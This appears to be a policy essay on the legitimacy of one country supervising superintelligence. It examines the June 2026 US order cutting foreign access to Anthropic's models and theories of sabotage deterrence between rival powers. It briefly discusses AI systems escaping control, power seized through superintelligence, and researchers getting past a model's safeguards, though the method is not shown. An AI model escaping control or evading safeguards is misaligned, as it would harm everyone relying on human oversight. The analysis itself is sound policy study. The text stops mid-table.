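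Future people and animals cannot vote. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent those who cannot take part, such as future generations. Digital minds might be able to vote, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that anyone could then gain votes by making copies. A society would have to deny some minds equal votes, limit the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever could pay for the most copies.

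Future people can't consent, which is a good reason to appoint proxies for them and to avoid permanent decisions, whoever is in charge. It doesn't excuse leaving out living foreigners, whom a government could ask. They may also be better guardians of the future than one country's voters, because they would bring more views about what it should be like.

### Authority from good results

A national supervisor might earn its authority by governing well. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people taking part in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) cites Scharpf's view that the European Union relies almost entirely on output legitimacy, and adds that this makes the EU's authority fragile when people dispute its results.

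Superintelligence might make it cheap to provide for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy 50 to 75 times as large as in 2017, in which 5% of world output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. They argue that fairness requires some share for everyone exposed to the risk, including, in their example, a girl in Azerbaijan. The payment would compensate her for that risk but give her no way to object to later ones.

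The philosopher Joseph Raz gives a more precise version of the argument from results. He holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, a patient who wants to recover has reason to follow a good doctor's orders. Every country has reason to avoid being destroyed by misaligned AI, so a supervisor much better at recognising dangerous training runs could have legitimate authority over countries, including those that had never agreed to it.

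That authority would be narrow. Knowing which models are dangerous doesn't qualify anyone to decide how Brazil should run its schools or who should own resources in space. David Estlund, another philosopher, calls the jump from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". The power a superintelligence gave its supervisor would probably extend much further than the expertise that justified it.

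People also need a way to check that the supervisor does better. Central banks publish their decisions and aim for inflation rates that anyone can look up. The first supervisor of superintelligence would have no track record, and a classified project would hide much of the evidence. Outsiders would need independent tests and a fair comparison with the alternatives, but a purely national arrangement does not have to provide either. They would also have to trust officials who need to satisfy only Americans to keep their jobs.

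### Power that nobody can check

Philip Pettit and other republican philosophers define freedom as non-domination, or not being at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power. ("Republican" here refers to a tradition of thought, not the American party.) Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but he could at any time, and the slave has to hope he stays kind.

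A country with a decisive strategic advantage would be in the master's position. It could share its wealth, leave every other government alone and still dominate them, because they would have no way to stop it if it changed its mind. A promise of restraint would help only if someone else could enforce it. Pettit's standard for a state is that its citizens share control of it equally. The nearest equivalent for outsiders would be some means of blocking or reversing decisions about them. A national arrangement fails this test more clearly than any of the others, however well the country behaves.

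Many countries already live with a much stronger neighbour, so perfect non-domination may be out of reach. But these countries can seek allies, trade with other countries or deter an invasion. The danger is that superintelligence could remove all these options at once.

Rost also considers the problem that people might be unable to judge the AI itself. The paper examines a superintelligence that has a limited role in government and that people can formally override. It tests this arrangement on legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct the AI, non-domination, keeping decisions local, and resilience. The arrangement fails four of these six tests for reasons that better engineering alone would not remove. Better institutions might keep decisions local and avoid reliance on a single system. But Rost finds no existing theory of how people could accept reasons they cannot follow,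 or contest the decisions of a mind that far surpasses them.

Rost also finds that safeguards that normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, yet legislators can still question its governor and choose the next one. But if nobody can tell whether a superintelligence has done well, questioning or replacing it becomes much less useful.

The same could happen to officials who are formally in charge of a superintelligence. If they could not judge its advice, Americans would be ruled without a meaningful say too, and their votes would count for less than one would expect from the population figures. Even if the officials could judge it, foreign governments with weaker AI might be unable to tell whether an order to close one of their laboratories was meant to protect safety or to keep them behind. Rost accepts that legitimacy would look less hopeless if researchers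 learned to make the AI's reasoning understandable, but that would help foreigners only if they could see the reasoning as well.

### A standard short of world democracy

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard that existing international bodies could realistically meet. They think a worldwide democracy is not feasible, because there is no global public that discusses common problems and no free press, courts and civil society to support it. Besides the presumption that rights-respecting democracies must consent, they propose three tests:

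- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution must not persist in serious injustices, above all violations of basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Integrity:** what it does must broadly match its stated goals and procedures.

A national supervisor could pass the first test by leaving foreigners physically secure and free, though it might fail if it sabotaged or attacked their laboratories. The second test depends on whether a wider arrangement could be ready in time. If it could, national control would lose much of its claim to legitimacy. A project would fail the integrity test if it asked for a lead so that it could work on safety and then used that lead to capture markets, or if it called itself temporary and kept extending its deadline.

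Outsiders can't apply these tests without information, so Buchanan and Keohane treat a persistent refusal to provide it as a sign of illegitimacy in itself. This conflicts with the idea of a single secret perimeter. A project could keep its model weights and security arrangements secret and still publish its rules, its safety results and its reasons for major decisions. If it published none of these, foreigners would have no good reason to assume it passed the tests.

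They also require that outsiders be able to challenge whom the institution answers to. Their example of the wrong kind of accountability is the World Bank, which has traditionally answered to its biggest donors and not to the people its rules affect. An American AI project could have the same fault even if Congress supervised it perfectly.

Buchanan and Keohane designed their tests of legitimacy for bodies like the WTO, which states create by agreement and which have no armies. It would be strange to hold a government with superintelligence to a lower standard. A supervisor of advanced AI that passed these tests would still have only a modest claim to authority, and a purely national supervisor would start without the consent and openness the tests require.

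Foreigners might gain enforceable limits on the supervisor first and a vote much later. Goodin (2010) notes in *Global democracy* that countries followed this order, limiting their rulers' arbitrary power and making them accountable long before everyone could vote. But British voters gained their rights over generations, and an intelligence explosion might not leave time for the later steps.

### Acting in an emergency

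The strongest defence of acting without consent is that there may be no time to get it. A doctor, for example, may operate on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die. Buchanan and Keohane similarly allow that an institution that fails one or two of their three tests can still be legitimate in extraordinary circumstances. This requires that no workable alternative exists, that having no institution at all would be bad enough, and that the institution is able and willing to correct its faults.

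An imminent misaligned superintelligence could meet the first two conditions. If a government discovered a few days before disaster that a foreign laboratory was about to lose control of its AI, it would have a good case for intervening without a worldwide vote, just as the doctor has a good case for operating.

Most proposals for national control plan for the emergency years ahead, when a government could still ask other countries for their consent. A government that races towards superintelligence also helps to create the danger it later cites to justify its control. Bostrom and colleagues want institutions that can decide quickly, but they offer the alternative of slowing the technology down until slower institutions can keep up. An emergency that a government could have avoided is a weaker excuse for acting without consent.

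The defence also covers only what the emergency requires. It might justify guarding the weights, stopping a dangerous training run or temporarily preventing others from starting one. It would not justify deciding who owns the solar system or what powers other governments may keep, because those decisions could wait until people had time to discuss them.

Rost describes how the Senate in ancient Rome could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months, and only to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. The arrangement depended on other Romans being able to hold the dictator to these limits, and four centuries later Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

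A national supervisor of superintelligence could accept similar limits, but they would mean little to foreigners unless someone outside the government could enforce them. Under a purely national arrangement, the same government would declare the emergency, use the extra power and decide when the emergency was over.

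## Do other countries trust the United States with this role?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from the most capable AI model then on public sale. It gave its allies no say and lifted the ban 18 days later. The episode showed people outside the United States, on a small scale, what supervision by a single country might be like for them. Other countries' responses are evidence about how legitimate they consider American authority over AI.

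### The order of 12 June

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies and agencies that use it to find and fix flaws in important software.

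Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including those in the United States without permanent residence. Some of Anthropic's own staff fell into that group. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

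| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits it to selected organisations |
| Late April | The White House opposes a plan to give Mythos to about 70 more organisations |
| 2 June | President Trump creates a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
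| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Foreign access to Mythos was already narrow before the order, at first because Anthropic thought the model too dangerous to sell widely. TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that when the company wanted to extend access to about 120 organisations in total, the White House objected over security and computing capacity. A few foreign bodies still got access. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government laboratory that tests new models, evaluated an early version in April, and *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) notes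 that Canada's government gained access in early June.

Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos after a meeting on 29 May. Some accounts of the June order list ENISA among the users who were cut off, but Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that an ENISA official had confirmed in early June that the agency did not yet have active access. The EU therefore lost only the offer of access.

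### What the two sides claimed

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) bases this on a copy of his letter. The immediate trigger was a report that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

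Officials say they tried persuasion before imposing export controls. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Another official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says US officials also thought one partner already using Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, was too closely linked to China.

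Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws, all of them already known. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. After two more weeks of testing, it reported that several weaker models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but it objected to the process and wanted Congress to set up one that was transparent and based on technical facts.

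The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company within two days, and Anthropic says the government's testing centre later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the government never published its evidence, so officials in London or Brussels who wanted to know whether the danger was real had to choose between two American accounts. One came from a company with a product to sell, and the other from an administration that was already fighting that company over its military contracts.

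### A new use of export law

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company of a new licence requirement. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person.

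It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A person in Paris who sends Fable a question gets an answer but never receives the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* likens this to cloud computing, which the department has traditionally treated as a service outside its export rules. The department could object that rivals can copy a model by training their own on its replies. The essay argues that this objection is weak, because the department has said before that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

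Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal theory was at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. But he pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would hardly have been necessary if the power already existed. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The department lifted the order a week later, which left unsettled whether it had the power to impose it.

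Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order. He explained that such letters, unlike ordinary licences, do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). So the US government could cut off its closest allies without the consent of the State Department, which manages relations with them.

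On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things and who would decide when to restore access. These were good questions for a legislature to ask, but none was about allied governments or foreign users.

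### The terms of the reversal

The first relaxation, on 26 June, applied only to Mythos 5 and to a list of approved organisations. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Four days later he lifted the rest. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

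Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that he set no criteria for doing so and provided for no notice, hearing or appeal. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know the department has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the voluntary scheme for testing models before release. Companies that have seen a rival lose its best product overnight will probably feel pressure to take part.

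Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power and advance copies of its threat reports. It said it hoped this might become a template for global coordination, but it made no comparable promise to foreign governments. Even after the controls ended, the company was still coordinating with Washington over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

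### How other governments reacted

European politicians who agree on little else concluded within a day that relying on foreign AI was risky. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said a country that depends on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". In Britain, Al Carns, who had resigned as armed forces minister that week, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were trying out. Rennolds collected these and other responses in *'Wake-up call'* (2026), including one from the Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders, who wanted access to Fable restored.

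There are reasons to discount these statements somewhat. Fable had been public for only three days, so any hospital's trial of it had barely begun. French presidential candidates also have an obvious reason to call for national champions, and Mistral, the leading French developer, stood to gain from the alarm.

Governments in office were more restrained. Bertuzzi reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) that the European Commission warned against discriminatory controls. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," but that Canadians would be doing something wrong if they failed to learn from it and diversify. Gillies and Ma, who quote him in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney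 warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026), add that he linked the order to Canada's wider effort to depend less on American trade.

Carney's comment separates two reasons for distrusting the United States. A government may believe that the country means harm, or that its decisions will follow American concerns and may change without warning, regardless of who is right about a particular flaw. Most of the governments seem to have had the second reason in mind, which is harder for Washington to remove because an assurance of goodwill does not address it.

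The order also conflicted with American commercial policy. The Trump administration wants other countries to build on American chips, models and cloud services, but Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that it cannot easily sell these while refusing foreigners the best models. Brookings compares the damage to that from the Snowden leaks of 2013, which revealed American surveillance of allies, because the surveillance and the order both treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to respond in kind.

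Most of the governments that reacted publicly were friendly to the United States and wanted more access to its AI. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access at the G7 summit in France that week. Much less is known about reactions in countries that had never been offered Mythos and were not at the summit, although they make up most of the world.

### Asking for access

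Several governments first responded by asking Washington to restore their access. Britain lobbied for an exemption and made no progress. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that one source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, and that officials indicated they would rather lift the ban for everyone than for particular allies. The EU opened its own talks with the White House. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) observes that the EU was negotiating with the government that could switch the model off rather than with the company that made it.

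President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that "we" would not buy models that somebody could switch off overnight, as quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). On the same day, he led talks with other G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies about getting the best models through a scheme for "trusted partners", as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. The two are compatible, since a buyer who threatens to leave may get better terms, but the threat is weak if Europe has nothing as good to buy instead.

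A trusted-partner scheme might help the countries inside it and worry the others. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) predicts that talk of such a scheme will increase fears of a gap in capability and cybersecurity between countries with access and those without. The scheme would also leave the United States to decide who is trusted.

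Access after the ban was uneven. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, three months after the offer. By then Anthropic had released version 5.1 to other partners. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Britain's institute did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although comparable American bodies did. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic gave no public explanation, but at about the same time OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release, so this may have been one company's decision and not a policy. Either way, the institute had no right to see the model and depended on an American company to offer it.

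### Programmes for independence

Governments had other plans to reduce their dependence, many of which predated the order. The European Commission proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package, which covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software, at the beginning of June. Canada published a national AI strategy shortly before the order, promising to work with like-minded countries so that Canadians would have a choice of AI tools. Bracy places both before 12 June, so neither was a reaction to the order, although the order made them easier to defend.

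In December 2024 Canada announced C$2 billion for domestic AI computing power. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training AI. Britain set aside up to £500 million in 2025 for a unit to support British AI companies. These sums are large for public technology programmes but small for the AI industry. Private investment in American AI in 2025 alone was more than ten times the EU figure, which was meant to cover several years.

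After the order, many Europeans called for faster development of their own AI. French politicians across the spectrum wanted more support for Mistral. Clemens Fuest, head of the German economic institute ifo, called for more European data centres, chip factories and energy infrastructure. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban proved the need for "sovereign AI capability". Speeches made in June commit governments to little, however, and budgets over the next few years will be a better measure of how much trust the United States lost.

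Europe is far behind American AI companies. Mistral was in talks to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). Anthropic's most recent valuation was $965 billion, about 42 times as much. A European model would protect Europe against an order like that of 12 June, which concerned access to particular models. But it would still run mostly on American-designed chips, so it would not protect Europe against an order that stopped their supply.

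Buying AI from several suppliers is quicker than building it. A hospital that can move its work from Claude to another company's model within a day loses much less if one of them becomes unavailable. If all its suppliers are American, though, the hospital is still exposed to a decision by the US government. Chinese open-weight models reduce that exposure because nobody can withdraw a copy that the hospital already holds, and Chatham House notes that some countries prefer them. They were also a few months behind the best American models and raised concerns about relying on China.

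### What people outside the United States say

Politicians' statements are a poor guide to public opinion. *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, is the best cross-national evidence. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and added American respondents from a separate survey. It asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively.

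| Trusted to regulate AI effectively | Median share with a lot of trust or some trust |
|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% |
| European Union | 53% |
| United States | 37% |
| China | 27% |

Half the countries surveyed were above each median and half were below. India therefore counts the same as Greece, and the medians are not shares of the world's population. The sample also favors the EU, because nine of the 25 countries are members and their citizens were partly judging their own institutions. The survey did not include China.

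Even so, the result is a problem for supporters of American supervision. In the typical country, little more than a third of people trusted the United States to regulate AI well. More people trusted their own governments, which a supervisor with the final say could overrule. The United States' ten-point advantage over China fits the argument that American custody would be more acceptable than Chinese. But respondents did not have to choose between the two, and many may have distrusted both.

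The wording matters more than the exact figures, because "regulate the use of AI effectively" probably made people think of chatbots, privacy and jobs. Someone could trust the United States to regulate AI well for Americans and still object to American officials deciding which AI laboratories may operate in Brazil. Someone else might doubt that the United States regulates AI well, because it has little federal law on AI, yet still prefer it to any other country for controlling a dangerous AI system. A useful survey would describe the arrangement and ask whether people would accept a particular order under it, such as one to close a laboratory in their own country.

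Pew's interviews also ended more than a year before the ban, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. Opinions about American AI policy tend to move with opinions about the president, which can change much faster than an institution. A supervisor that foreigners accepted only under presidents they liked would have weak perceived legitimacy.

Behaviour is no easier to interpret. Foreign users went back to Fable in July, and ENISA accepted an older version of Mythos after months of negotiation. This shows that they wanted the products, but not that they accept the authority of the government that controlled them, any more than buying Russian gas showed that Germans accepted Moscow's authority.

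### Dependence or restraint?

Many Europeans took the episode as proof of their dependence on the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* describes it as the moment the "kill switch", long discussed as a threat, became real. A letter from one official had cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product. Allies got no warning, and their requests for exemptions failed.

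The harm was small, however, because the models had been out for only three days and customers could still use older ones or OpenAI's competing model. According to Anthropic's tests, other systems could do the work that had alarmed the government. The order showed that the United States can withdraw an advanced model worldwide at short notice, but not how much damage that would do once hospitals, banks and armies relied on it.

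Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, makes the best case that Washington was not targeting Europe. Officials reportedly wanted the models withdrawn for everyone and had first asked Anthropic to do so voluntarily. They had no quick legal way to stop Americans from using an American product, but export law let them act against foreigners. Christakis therefore attributes the distinction between Americans and foreigners to the statute, not hostility, and notes that in practice the models became unavailable in Chicago as well as Lyon. He still criticises the distinction because it blocked a French engineer defending a power grid but not an American criminal.

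That argument is convincing about the first two weeks, but less so about what happened next. On 26 June more than 100 American institutions regained access to Mythos 5, while foreign governments were still waiting to hear when they would. Fable, the weaker and more restricted version, returned to everyone at the same time. So the United States treated foreigners equally in restoring the consumer product, but put its own institutions first for the more dangerous one. It would probably handle an early superintelligence more like Mythos.

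Supporters of American supervision can fairly argue that the government showed restraint in how it ended the order, and that a government bent on domination would have behaved differently. It lifted the controls without a court order in under three weeks, once Anthropic had fixed the reported problem. It kept the power to reimpose them, but it didn't demand ownership of the company or use the ban to extract concessions from other countries.

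But competition may explain much of this restraint. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an opinion piece in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the ban was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Several news outlets pointed to criticism from industry and fear that foreign rivals would catch up, though TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this is their analysis and not an official explanation. A country with a decisive strategic advantage would face no such competition, so if these accounts are right, the United States' behaviour in June 2026 is weak evidence of how it would behave with that advantage.

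Those who visibly pressured the government were also mostly American: the company, its industry and members of Congress. Foreign governments regained access once the Americans had settled the matter among themselves. By the standard of non-domination, foreigners were no freer on 1 July than on 12 June, because the same official could reimpose the controls.

Three weeks is also a short time only at today's pace of AI progress. If AI systems made progress ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, a country cut off for 18 days would miss as much as it would now miss in six months.

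## How would rival powers react to a single-country project?

After the June 2026 order, America's allies mostly asked Washington to restore their access. China and Russia did not have that option, because the order's stated purpose was to keep them out. If either country came to think that the United States was building a system that could disarm it, it could try to catch up, steal the work, sabotage the project or negotiate limits.

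### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's attempt to protect itself makes another less safe. The second state arms in response, and both can end up worse off even though neither wanted to attack. An American superintelligence project could easily create this dilemma. Its supporters would describe it as a way to gain time for safety work and keep dictators from building superintelligence first, but a Chinese military planner would see data centres and models that could serve just as well for an attack.

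The planner would also have read what Americans write about such projects. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. American export controls would look just as hostile. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong, opens by describing a nearly decade-long campaign to restrict China's technology industries.

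An American president could promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, but China could not hold the next president to that promise. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect that it would not reassure Russia either. American officials also struggle to judge China's motives, for instance when it refuses Nvidia's chips.

In an ordinary arms race, a state that falls behind can build more weapons the next year. Hendrycks and Khoja call most military gaps "costly but bearable". If one country gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals might never be able to catch up, so a rival that wanted to stop the leader would have to act before then. Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed rival might prefer a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, to losing its deterrent permanently. They cite a war game in which the countries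 that were behind regularly went to war with the leader. The game reflects what its players found plausible, and a government may act differently.

Better security would not prevent a hostile reaction from rivals and could make it worse. If a rival's spies can get into the project, the rival keeps up and the lead disappears, but a rival that is shut out may see force as its only option. The single guarded perimeter that Harris and Harris want would also give an attacker one obvious target.

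### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would sabotage any rival that came close to dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter anyone from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence.

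Sabotage by rival powers could range from covert interference with training to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI projects are easy targets because the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

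This is also an argument against an American monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think a national project modelled on the Manhattan Project wrongly assumes that rivals would let it finish. They expect Plan B to lead to sabotage well before the United States has a large enough lead to use some of it for safety.

For the standoff to be stable, each side needs to see enough of the other's work to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Each also needs some idea of what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems, as the trigger. Both sides also need to understand the steps between sabotage of a training run and war, so that sabotage doesn't lead straight to war.

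Projects must also stay vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers could resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attacks would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. The reported plan to split up and harden Stargate UAE suggests that such hardening may already be starting, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

### Would threats of sabotage keep the peace?

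Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, doubts that the threat of sabotage is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur may not need to hit them all, since corrupting one important training run could delay the leader by months. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but unlike Iran, both China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

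Mazarr also sees no obvious point at which to attack. He expects each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact thresholds. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test how destructive it would have to be.

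That comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas AI takes over research gradually and out of sight. AI did much more of Anthropic's research in August 2026 than in March, but no single day stood out as the moment to object.

David Abecassis objects that full automation might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months to years. They add that if full automation is too late a threshold, inspections could support earlier ones.

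Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raise a more basic problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival sabotages it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason not to try. Suppose success is worth 100 to a country and the attempt uses resources worth 5. If sabotage only destroys the project, trying is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 5, where *q* is the chance of successful sabotage, and the country will keep trying unless *q* is above 95%. If sabotage also leads to a conflict that does the country another 100 in damage, it should stop once *q* exceeds about 48%. The deterrent therefore works much better when sabotage might start a war, but that risk also makes it dangerous.

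Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on defences instead of research, and might avoid the riskiest methods. If it ignored every warning, others would learn how aggressive it was. They also argue that many complaints about MAIM are really complaints about racing, because the temptation to sabotage would exist even if no one had named it.

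The temptation to strike first is real, but a government can make it stronger or weaker. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a country protects itself by striking first, whereas neither side could gain from doing so under mutual assured destruction. Mazarr would have the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI, improve their intelligence and keep investing so that neither falls far behind. He would also disperse and harden data centres, though Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy hardening could look like escalation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend resilience, because they think the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage drives the danger.

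The disagreement is mostly about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects many small steps and uneven progress across fields, with no single moment when one country could dominate. In that case, hardened data centres would make everyone calmer, but they could remove rivals' last means of stopping the leader if progress were sudden.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for the United States racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. Its supporters assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that rival governments are rational and know about this advantage. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and draw three conclusions from them.

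If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, its rivals would have a reason to attack. They would not have this reason if they had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but this would be hard because the data centres would be so large. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

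The second conclusion is that a country seeking military dominance through AI could lose control of the system it builds. Rivals would have time to match slow progress, so an advantage over every other army probably requires very fast progress. That leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. The third conclusion is that whoever commanded such a system could also overpower opponents at home, so an American victory might end American democracy, which the victory was meant to protect.

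The argument about war establishes why rivals might attack, but not how likely they are to do so. They would have to strike before superintelligence existed, when American nuclear weapons could still deter them. They might also get little warning of the kind of sudden leap the second argument relies on. But they could attack early, for instance if they saw an unusually large data centre under construction.

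The argument about control is a good one against a close race, but it is weaker against a country with a long lead, because that country could slow down at the dangerous point, as under Plan B. The current American lead is too short for that.

The argument about democracy should worry citizens, but it fits badly with the rest of the paper, in which Katzke and Futerman model states as caring above all about their own survival. A president who expected to control the superintelligence might see the concentration of power as a benefit.

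Even if racing is dangerous, a government might think restraint is more dangerous. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If the US government considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will race. To avoid a race, each country has to believe that the other will hold back too.

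### When racing beats restraint

The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates. Each country values sole control of a safe superintelligence at 10, mutual restraint at 7, and either catastrophe or domination by the rival at 0. Racing alone carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If both race, haste and the danger of war raise that chance to 40%. Both are equally likely to win, so the race is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 to each.

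| Payoffs (United States, China) | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains itself | 7, 7 | 0, 9 |
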